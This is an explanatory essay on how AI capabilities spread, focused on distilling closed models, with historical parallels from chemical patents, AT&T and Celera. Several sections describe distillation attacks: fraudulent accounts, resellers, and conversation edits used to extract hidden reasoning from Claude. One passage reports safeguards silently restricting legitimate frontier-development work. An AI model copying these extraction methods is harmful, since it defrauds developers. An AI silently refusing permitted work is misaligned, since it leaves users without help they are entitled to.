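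Researchers also move between countries. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist in December 2025. But China no longer depends on such people the way Rhode Island depended on Slater. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad. They could learn from colleagues at home. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they feared the researchers would reveal secrets, as Parliament had feared its craftsmen would.

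Thieves can take anything a company has written down, even a secret that fits into one sentence. Theft can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of jobs. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. Courts can order former employees to return files but can do little about what they remember.

A stolen one-sentence description of a technique is most useful to a company already close to the frontier. Its engineers understand what the description refers to, can try the technique in a training run and can tell whether it is working. A beginner would need many more such descriptions. Secrecy therefore works best against companies that are far behind, which threaten the leader least.

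### Can a model replace the instructor?

AI systems can already do much of what the Institute of Barbarian Books did. A student in Cairo can ask one to explain an English or Chinese paper in Arabic, then ask what an unfamiliar term means in that paper. That removes most of the language barrier of 1870. An AI agent can also turn a paper's description into working code and run it, which exposes many of the steps the paper omits.

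Know-how about training models is also easier to write down than a spinner's movements. Engineers do nearly all of their work on computers, which can record each setting and its result. Much of their knowledge is tacit only because they are too busy to write it down or their employers would rather not publish it.

There is some evidence that AI can pass on unwritten skills. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most and the best workers gained little, apparently because the assistant had learned the best workers' habits and suggested them to everyone else.

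The assistant could do this because it was trained on the company's own conversations. A public model was not trained on the internal records of OpenAI or Moonshot, so it can explain what they have published, but its account of the rest is guesswork. It can test those guesses by experiment, but some problems appear only in very large models, as Moonshot found with Muon, and each large experiment takes a lot of computing power. As explanations become easier to get, followers are therefore limited less by know-how and more by chips, and those with plenty of chips benefit much more than those with few.

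Frontier developers may gain even more. Toner says they increasingly use their own models, including unreleased ones, to automate their work. Those models can have access to failed experiments and internal discussions that outsiders lack. If this automation speeds up the developers' research enough, their lead could grow even as everyone else finds it easier to learn what they did the previous year.

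Today, someone who steals a weights file gets a model's abilities but little of its developer's experience. If a developer trained a model on its own research records so that the model could help design the next one, the weights would also contain some of that experience, and anyone who copied the file would get both.

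## Learning from a rival's product by reverse engineering and distillation

A company that cannot hire its rival's engineers can still buy the rival's product and study it. This is reverse engineering, and how much it reveals depends on the product and the buyer's tools.

### Why chemists started patenting

For a long time, nobody could learn much about how to make a chemical by buying some. Painters used Prussian blue, a pigment discovered in Berlin in about 1706, for years before anyone published the recipe in 1724. It was published because someone sent it from Germany to an English naturalist, not because a chemist had analysed the pigment.

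Chemical analysis improved greatly in the late nineteenth century. August Kekulé proposed a ring structure for benzene, the basis of many synthetic dyes, in 1865, and Dmitri Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869. A trained chemist with a sample of a new dye could increasingly work out its structure and look for a way to make it. Moser compared American exhibits at four world's fairs and found that chemical inventors turned to patents during this period, while machine builders' use of them hardly changed.

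| Share of American exhibits with a patent | 1851 | 1876 | 1893 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 0% of 32 | 3.6% of 139 | 19.0% of 63 | 18.9% of 90 |
| Manufacturing machinery | 43.8% of 32 | 44.0% of 468 | 49.4% of 358 | 47.1% of 34 |

The 19% figure for chemicals in 1893 represents only 12 exhibits, but the 1876 figure was 5 out of 139, and a jump that large is very unlikely to be chance. Machinery showed no similar rise, though it should have if patents had become more attractive to everyone. Machines were already easy to copy in 1851, so their builders had relied on patents all along. But the kinds of chemicals on show also changed over those 64 years, which could explain some of the increase.

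Moser argues that inventors turn from secrecy to patents when their products become easier to copy. *Innovation without Patents* (2012), Moser's study of more than 8,000 British and American exhibits, supports this. Whether inventors patented depended heavily on how easily rivals in their industry could reverse-engineer a product, and little on differences between the two countries' patent laws.

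The shift to patenting may also have helped ideas spread, because patents are published. Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, found that American innovation became less geographically concentrated after chemical patenting increased.

American rose breeders once could not patent new varieties. In Moser's example, the nursery Conard & Jones spent two years introducing the Father Hugo rose to the United States. Within three years, competitors had bought plants, grown more from their shoots and put their own on sale. Congress created a patent for plants in 1930. Most early plant patents were for roses, but breeders still patented only 10% to 35% of new varieties.

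### How distillation works

A closed AI model is a bit like a dye in 1850, because customers get the product without the recipe. In distillation, a developer learns from the product by sending prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and saving the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to give the good ones to the same prompts. Over many prompts, the student picks up some of the teacher's skill, although the developer never sees the teacher's weights.

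Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to shrink large models that recognised images and speech. They noticed that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct label. The label on a photograph might be just "dog", but a teacher might give dog 95%, wolf 5% and car almost nothing, so a student can learn that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

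To bring out the smaller probabilities, they divided the teacher's raw scores, z, by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities, p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores are 5 for dog, 2 for wolf and −1 for car. With T = 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.2%. With T = 3, they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student's own scores give its probabilities, q, in the same way, and training adjusts the student to reduce the loss:

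L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. At T = 3, a student that gives 50%, 25% and 25% has a loss of 0.93, while one that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.83. If the correct labels are available, a second term rewards the student for getting those right too.

In one experiment, Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the handwritten digits they used to train a student model. After they adjusted the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher model gave to "3" for images of other digits.

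Companies that sell access to language models usually send their customers only text, without the full set of probabilities behind it. Someone distilling such a model therefore treats each word the teacher wrote as the right answer. In the formula, p becomes 1 for that word and 0 for all others, so the loss is −log q. It is 0.69 if the student gave the word a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Each word conveys less than a full set of probabilities would, but an answer can contain thousands of words, including the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if the customer can access it. Developers also use teachers to create practice tasks and to grade a student's attempts.

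### What the student gains and what it lacks

For its 2025 R1 paper, DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, one by reinforcement learning and the other on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The first copy solved 47% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition and the second solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. For a model of that size, imitating a stronger model worked much better than reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all of its reasoning, which a rival usually cannot do.

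*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested commercial models as teachers for a much smaller student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On school-level word problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked answers from Google's, Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The worked answers helped much less on harder competition problems, where the student scored 11% without them and 12% to 16% with them.

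Even the large gain probably overstates how much the model learned from its teachers. Meta reported that its own tuned version of that Llama model scored 77.7% on the same word problems. Much of the ability must have been within the model's reach already, and it may mainly have learned from the worked answers to write out its steps.

Distillation works much better when the student model can train on the teacher's full reasoning. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation") reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. With only summaries of the reasoning, it scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by about nine points, but the student was still very capable.

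A student model tends to learn what its developer asked the original model about. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the imitations about as highly as the original, but tests of knowledge and coding showed little improvement outside the subjects the training answers covered. The students picked up ChatGPT's confident style more easily than its knowledge. Today's students start from much stronger models, so the gap may be smaller now.

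Toner told the Senate that developers can use distillation to speed up or replace some phases of development, but not to steal a whole model. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher able to recite its private training data may pass some of it to any student that learns from its answers, even if the student's developer did not ask for it.

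### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

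Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. But OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese firms, and Toner considered the evidence strong.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distill R1 into small models. But in some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. A few thousand such exchanges could improve a model more than a million ordinary ones.

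In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges that it linked to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Comparing this total with the one in the February report does not show how fast distillation grew, because two of the three companies were not in the earlier report and Anthropic may also have become better at detecting distillation.

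*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports evidence from a November Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, company filings and government documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

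These researchers described their methods in published papers, and many of the projects aimed at small models that are cheap to run, for instance in factories. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distil American models. The review therefore shows that distillation is common in China, but it is weaker evidence about how much the best Chinese models derive from American ones.

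An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Toner said in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only cause or even the primary one, and that no one could tell from public information how much it mattered.

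The most specific estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers. According to The News International, they put their lag behind the best American models at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if they lost distillation entirely. If so, distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. That is a big advantage in this industry, but a developer that would be only nine months behind without it must be doing most things well. However, the estimate is a forecast, and it was reported second-hand.

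Making distillation harder may already be delaying rival models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of American safeguards, according to an unnamed source. The company did release a smaller model that week. The effect of safeguards may be hard to isolate from now on, because new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect the same month.

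### What governments did

On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation attacks and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memo to share information with American developers and help coordinate their defences. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted that distilled models lack the full capabilities of the originals, but worried that they could match them on selected tests at a fraction of the cost.

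On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers in a joint warning. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that later that month China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

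By mid-October, the US government had not put any of these companies on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and models "substantially derived" from them, including by distillation.

That last phrase would be hard to apply. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then converts a huge number of documents with the small model and trains a third model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the third model is distilled from GPT. A Pentagon supplier would have to answer the same question, about Chinese models instead of GPT, for every model in its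 software.

### What the law covers

Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, though it can be a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms prohibit this without permission. Lambert says developers have rarely enforced these terms, and a company that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted them.

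Copyright is unlikely to help developers much against distillation. It requires a human author, so probably nobody owns the copyright in text that a model wrote by itself. Developers have also generally assigned their customers any rights they might have in the answers, because few businesses would pay for text they could not use freely.

A court might refuse to enforce a contract that bans copying when the platform relying on it doesn't own the copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, the social network, against a company that had copied public posts from its site. X did not own the copyright in those posts, and the judge thought it was trying to create a private copyright system.

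Trade-secret law offers developers more protection. Toner suggests that a rival who uses distillation to recreate a developer's training data might be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Under the American statute, reverse engineering is not improper but misrepresentation is. A developer would therefore have a weak case against a customer who signed up honestly and trained a model on ordinary answers, but a better one against a customer who used false identities and deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden. Even if it won, the developer might struggle to collect damages from a company in Beijing.

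American and Chinese officials also distinguish distillation itself from how a developer obtains a rival model's answers. When they met in Chengdu in July, the Americans said that collecting answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing specific.

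Some boat builders copied a rival's hull without having to understand its design, by making a mould directly from a finished boat. Florida banned the practice in 1983, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1989 because a state could not give patent-like protection to an unpatented design already on public sale. Congress later passed a special law to protect boat hulls. Distillation resembles this kind of copying more than it resembles a chemist's analysis, because the student model's developer can use the result without learning how the teacher model works. New protection against distillation would probably have to come from Congress, as it did for hulls and roses. Some economists and lawyers instead want a legal right to distil.

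### What blocking costs

AI developers have no right over a model's answers comparable to the chemists' patents, so they are hiding more information instead. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

Anthropic has made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. With some newer models, accounts opened after August 31 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation, a method distillers had used to draw out hidden reasoning. An automated filter blocks suspicious requests, and Anthropic still charges for many of those it blocks. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and says it gave up significant revenue, since distillers pay for what they use.

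Defenses against distillation also burden ordinary customers. Anthropic puts its filter's false alarm rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, a business that sends a million legitimate requests a month would have 1,000 blocked, and might have to pay for them. Anthropic also warned developers that they might need to change software that shortens long conversations or switches tools partway through.

Researchers also worry about broader restrictions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that Anthropic's filters have often blocked legitimate work, and that no clear line separates developing frontier models from other AI research, including safety research. At Claude Fable 5's release, Anthropic told users when it suspected distillation but secretly limited help with developing frontier models. In June it apologised for the secrecy and promised to make those limits visible too (quoted in Willison,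 2026).

Distillers may respond to one developer's defences by moving to another developer. Toner says that American companies share some information about attacks, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this for fear of breaking competition law. Toner recommends that the Justice Department clarify what companies may share. Toner also warns against measures aimed only at distillation, which could take staff away from detecting cyberattacks or make American products worse.

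### Free-riding or common practice?

The case against distillation is that it lets rivals benefit from research they did not pay for. Suppose a developer spends $100 million teaching a model a new skill, and the skill earns $20 million a month until a rival matches it. If the rival needs nine months, the developer earns $180 million and makes a profit. If distillation cuts that to four months, the developer earns only $80 million and loses money. A skill that cost $50 million to develop would still be profitable, so distillation discourages the most expensive advances first.

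*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) argues that the law should normally allow reverse engineering because it usually takes enough time and money for the first inventor to recover their costs. It supports restrictions when a new method makes copying so quick and cheap that the inventor's lead disappears. MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day shows how quickly collection can begin, though a rival still has to train a model on what it collects. The DeepSeek researchers' estimate suggests that distillation shortens the lead considerably but does not eliminate it.

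The case for distillation is that nearly everyone in the industry uses it. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that his institute's Olmo models learned from both open and closed ones. Frontier developers also trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so it is awkward for them to object when others learn from their output.

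Distillation could still do harm, since both practices could discourage people from producing the original work, but that awkwardness is a good reason to apply the same standard to both. Lambert would stop companies from using false identities or extracting hidden reasoning, and would call this abuse rather than distillation. He fears that broader rules would mostly hurt American academics and small companies, because Chinese developers would keep distilling anyway.

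Distillation may also help the leaders. Lambert relays the writer Kevin Xu's suggestion that Chinese developers who depend on American teacher models may never learn what they need to overtake American developers. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly feared that relying on distillation would discourage original work. If so, blocking distillation could widen the gap for a while and then produce stronger competitors. However, DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish methods that American developers find worth studying, so they are not learning by imitation alone.

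## What happened when protected technology was forced open

Some American investors want developers to have a legal right to distil. Governments have overridden the owners of technology before, usually through compulsory licensing, which lets others use a patent without the owner's consent. Economists have treated several such episodes as natural experiments, comparing technologies that became free to use with similar ones that did not.

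### German chemical patents in American hands

Between 1900 and 1910, German firms received 70% of American patents on synthetic organic chemicals. In October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. A week before the armistice, it confiscated them. A new body, the Chemical Foundation, then sold American firms cheap licences, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

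Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, sorted almost 129,000 American chemical patents into 7,248 narrow technologies. American firms had licensed at least one enemy-owned patent in 336 of these. After 1918, patenting by American inventors rose about 20% more in the licensed technologies than in the others. Tariffs and better schooling cannot easily explain this difference, because they helped both groups. French inventors, who could not get the licences, did not start patenting more in the licensed technologies.

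The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore made further estimates based on all the patents that firms could have licensed. These suggested that the firms' choices had, if anything, made the effect look smaller than it was. The size of the effect is less certain, because the increase fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant when Moser and Voena kept only primary categories, which describe a patent's main subject.

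The licences also took a long time to have an effect. Applications did not increase strongly until about 1928, six to nine years after firms had obtained most of the licences. One reason is that the patents left out much of what a manufacturer needed to know. BASF's patents on making ammonia gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but were vague about the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate the process. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company bought Bayer's American machinery along with its patents, but the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and the company could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell.

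Firms seem to have filled the gap through practice. The increase in Du Pont's patenting associated with a licence was about four times as large when Du Pont held the licence as when another firm did. This is only suggestive, because Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it was already doing. The effect was strongest in the 1930s, when the arrival of émigré chemists may also have contributed, but the increase was already visible in 1927.

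### The inventors who lost their patents

Opponents of compulsory licensing argue that it discourages inventors whose patents are licensed from inventing more. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) tests this using German patent records, comparing 101 fields of chemistry in which American firms had licensed German patents with 111 in which they had not.

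| German inventors' patents per field per year | 1900–1918 | 1919–1930 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields with licensed patents | 10.77 | 16.49 | 5.72 |
| Other fields | 5.05 | 5.54 | 0.49 |

The difference between the two increases is about 5.2 patents a year. Some of that reflects growth unrelated to licensing, since foreigners' patenting in Germany also varied between fields. After allowing for this, Baten and colleagues found about three extra patents a year, or 28% of the earlier level. Among patents that owners paid to renew for at least five years, the increase was 17%, so some of the extra patents were probably not worth much. Firms may have taken them out to obstruct new competitors.

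The 50 firms that had lost patents to American licensees also patented more in the affected fields. The estimated increase is 91% for the whole period but 35% up to 1924. The later years are harder to interpret because the largest firms merged into IG Farben, and Baten and colleagues had to divide its patents among the original members. They suggest that the threat of American competition pushed German firms to invent more, since the increase was largest in fields where competition had been weak.

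Fields with licensing were already larger before 1918, and patenting in them may have been growing slightly faster. Allowing for earlier trends makes the estimated effect bigger, which suggests that faster earlier growth doesn't explain it. But in azo dyes, the field with the most licensed patents, German patenting fell from about 29 patents a year to 24.

The German firms had also lost only their American patents. They could still use their German ones, and by 1921 they were competing in the United States again. German inventors kept patenting there, receiving 32 American patents in 1919 and 353 in 1930. They apparently did not expect Congress to confiscate patents regularly.

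### AT&T's patents

In 1949 the US government sued to break up AT&T, whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephone service and made over 90% of its telecommunications equipment. The Defense Department lobbied against the breakup, and a settlement in January 1956 left the company intact. In return, AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. More than half of the patents were mainly useful in other industries, because AT&T's Bell Labs had done basic science and war work. Its inventions included the transistor and the solar cell.

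In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured follow-on innovation by counting citations, since later inventors still had to cite a Bell patent after it became free. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from the same years and technology classes that had the same number of citations before 1949. From 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement.

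Young, small companies and individual inventors gained most. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Bell had usually charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, which many small companies could have afforded, so avoiding negotiations may have helped them as much as avoiding the fees. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licensing agreements with Bell, and their citations did not increase.

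There was no increase in telecommunications, the industry that the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so other companies could not sell telephones and had little use for free patents on them.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention. Once the patents were free, inventors had less to fear from admitting that they had built on one, so citations might have risen even if invention did not. But new patents also increased by 25% over five years in the affected fields, relative to similar ones. Watzinger and colleagues note that Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a 50% rise in later citations when courts struck down a patent. That figure is probably higher because people go to court over the patents that obstruct them most.

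Bell kept spending about the same share of its revenue on research, though shifted toward telecommunications. This is weak evidence about how other companies would react, because Bell was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits did not depend on royalties, and it could still charge reasonable fees for patents issued after the settlement.

### Celera's gene sequences

In the third case, a public project made the protected data available by producing it independently, without a confiscation or a court. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project put its sequences online for anyone to use. Celera let academics consult its data, but under its contracts they could not pass the data on, and companies had to pay for commercial use. These restrictions became pointless for each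 gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams compared about 1,700 genes that only Celera had sequenced by 2001 with genes that were already public. Scientists published 20% to 30% less research on what Celera's genes did, and companies developed fewer diagnostic tests from them. The gap remained years after the restrictions ended.

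The public project might have sequenced the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's genes look neglected even if its restrictions had no effect. Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. The total loss of research is harder to estimate, because a scientist put off by Celera's terms could study a different gene. The comparison also assumes that the genes would have been sequenced without the restrictions. Some might not have been available to anybody in 2001, because investors funded Celera expecting it to sell access, and competition from Celera sped up the public project.

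Bhaven Sampat and Williams later studied patents on genes and got a very different answer. On average, the patents had almost no effect on later research. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, whom applicants cannot choose.

The two results are compatible because patents and Celera's contracts restricted different things. The patent office had published both successful and unsuccessful applications, so scientists could read the sequences in both groups, and the only difference was whether somebody could sue. Patent owners seldom sued academics, many of whom paid little attention to patents. But nobody could get Celera's data without accepting the company's terms. Individual patents can also have an effect even when the average effect is close to zero. Myriad Genetics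 used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from selling tests, until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2013.

A closed AI model is more like Celera's database than a patented gene. Customers see only what the developer shows them, and they must first agree not to use the model to build a competitor. If the comparison is right, these terms could slow follow-on innovation more than a patent on the same model would.

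### Inventions that already existed

German chemists had already invented the dyes when American firms got their licences in 1919, and Bell Labs had already invented the transistor when AT&T settled. Opening an existing invention can hardly reduce the effort that went into it, so the data include the benefits but not most of the possible harm. That harm would come later, if people decided not to invent because they expected to lose their rights too.

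The invention in the earlier example costs $8 million and earns $10 million with protection or $5 million without. If its inventor sees a 20% chance that the government will open it, the expected earnings are $9 million, which still exceeds the cost. At a 50% chance they fall to $7.5 million, and the work is no longer worth doing. The break-even point is 40%. A single confiscation during a world war might barely change the inventor's estimate, whereas a standing policy could push it above 40%. Moser and Voena make a similar reservation about their own results, noting that licensing may do limited harm to incentives if it is a one-off response to an emergency.

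Compulsory licensing was fairly routine in the 1940s and 1950s, when American antitrust settlements opened tens of thousands of patents, so large companies had reason to think it could happen to them. The economist F. M. Scherer reported in 1977 that companies subject to compulsory licensing did not spend less on research than similar companies. But earlier research by Scherer and others had found signs that some of them patented less and kept more secret.

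AT&T also adapted once it knew the settlement was coming. Only patents issued before the settlement date would be free, and from early 1955 Bell's applications took longer to get through the patent office than other companies' did. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell was delaying them on purpose. So owners who expect to be forced to open their technology may keep inventing but release less, or release it later. An AI developer could easily do this, since it can use a new model internally for months before selling access to it.

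### Two proposals for American distillation

In September 2026, as American officials were accusing Chinese companies of distillation, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed letting American companies do it too. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) collects his remarks to CNBC and TechCrunch. He wants smaller American developers to be able to train open-weight models on frontier models' answers, as paying customers and without stolen credentials. He thinks a developer overreaches when it dictates what customers do with answers they have bought, especially if it trained on other people's work without asking.

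The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital offers a more detailed plan in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which starts from an oddity in the current rules. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, could legally train its Inkling model on data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their answers in the same way. If Kimi owes some of its ability to American models, as the US government alleges, then American companies are getting American know-how through a Chinese company.

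Sequoia proposes that frontier developers sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights could cover defined capabilities and exclude the newest models, as well as sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. Developers would meter and audit how buyers use the rights. Sequoia hopes for a voluntary market, but suggests that the government could make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts if that market doesn't develop.

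Tan's proposal is closest to lifting Celera's restrictions. It would cancel a contract term without giving anyone weights, training methods or hidden reasoning. It is modest in that respect, but it would apply to every future model, whereas each of the historical openings covered a fixed stock of existing knowledge.

A right to train on answers could also have little effect. AT&T had to license anyone who asked, but this right would not oblige a developer to sell its answers, or to show the reasoning that makes them most useful to a student model. A developer could respond by hiding more or turning away customers it suspected of distilling, much as Bell's telephone companies refused to connect other firms' telephones. To prevent that, Congress would have to add a duty to supply, and someone would have to set the price.

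Tan wants frontier models to keep a price premium that makes their business viable, and calls this balance a tightrope. Ordinary fees for answers would contribute very little to that premium. At ten cents an answer, the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 would cost $80,000.

Sequoia's plan looks more like the second half of the AT&T settlement, under which Bell had to license its later patents to anyone for a reasonable fee. The restriction to friendly countries recalls the Chemical Foundation, which licensed only Americans. But Sequoia's plan would hurt the American companies that the policy is meant to keep ahead, whereas the 1919 licensing hurt foreigners. If the market stays voluntary, the licensing isn't compulsory. The federal contracts would change that, though a developer could still turn them down. AT&T also had some choice, since it offered to license its patents in 1954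 to avoid a possible break-up.

The delay and the fee could protect incentives if the government set them well. In the earlier example, a skill cost $100 million to develop and earned $20 million a month, so a rival that distilled it in four months left the developer $20 million short. If licensees can start distilling on the day of release, their fees must cover that shortfall. If they must wait three months, the developer has the market to itself for seven months and earns $140 million before any fees. This assumes nobody distils the model secretly in the meantime.

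Both proposals would pass on much more than the wartime licences did. Du Pont's licence to make indigo did not give it the skill to do so, and the German firms had years to recover while the Americans learned. Training on a model's answers transfers some of the skill within months. American companies would probably benefit far sooner than the chemical firms did, and frontier developers would have far less time to adjust. So the finding that German inventors kept inventing after losing their American patents offers little reassurance to a company such as Anthropic.

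The benefits would also be difficult to confine to approved companies. Sequoia would let licensees publish the weights of the models they train. Chinese developers could then download those models and learn from them without needing fake accounts. Sequoia could require licensees to keep their models private, but then the plan would do little to give Americans an alternative to Qwen.

Tan and Sequoia both have money at stake. Many of Y Combinator's start-ups depend on AI models and would gain from cheaper ones. Sequoia has invested in Reflection, an American open-model developer that its proposal praises, but also in OpenAI, which would have to share. Venture capital as a whole, though, has a large stake in closed developers. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture money committed to American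 start-ups in the first half of the year. Both companies have been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models.

Other supporters of open models ask for less than Tan does. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, whose signatories include Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and IBM, accepts that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. It calls for targeted legal and commercial rules instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques. Sequoia's paid licences would fit that approach, but a general right to distil would go well beyond it.

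## Why inventors share, and why developers release open weights

The US government pushed AT&T into licensing its patents for free, and it confiscated the German chemical patents. But other inventors have voluntarily shown their work to competitors. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described what he called collective invention, in which rival firms reveal their improvements and build on one another's.

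### Blast furnaces and pumping engines

Allen's example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in north-east England. In the 1850s, a typical blast furnace there was about 50 feet high and used air heated to about 600°F. Over the next two decades, owners saved fuel by building furnaces of 80 feet or more and raising the air temperature to about 1,400°F. A company that built a slightly taller furnace told others how it performed, in conversation or in papers for engineering societies, and the next company could build a little taller. When a few firms went past 100 feet and saved no more fuel, their competitors learned from the result without having to pay for such a furnace themselves.

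Secrets were hard to keep in such a small district, and engineers wanted to be known for good work. Some firms also owned local iron ore, which became more valuable as the district's furnaces improved.

Cornwall's copper and tin mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there. Boulton & Watt supplied the best engines and charged for them in proportion to the fuel they saved. James Watt's patent was so broad that local engineers could not use their own improvements, and fuel efficiency stagnated until the patent expired in 1800.

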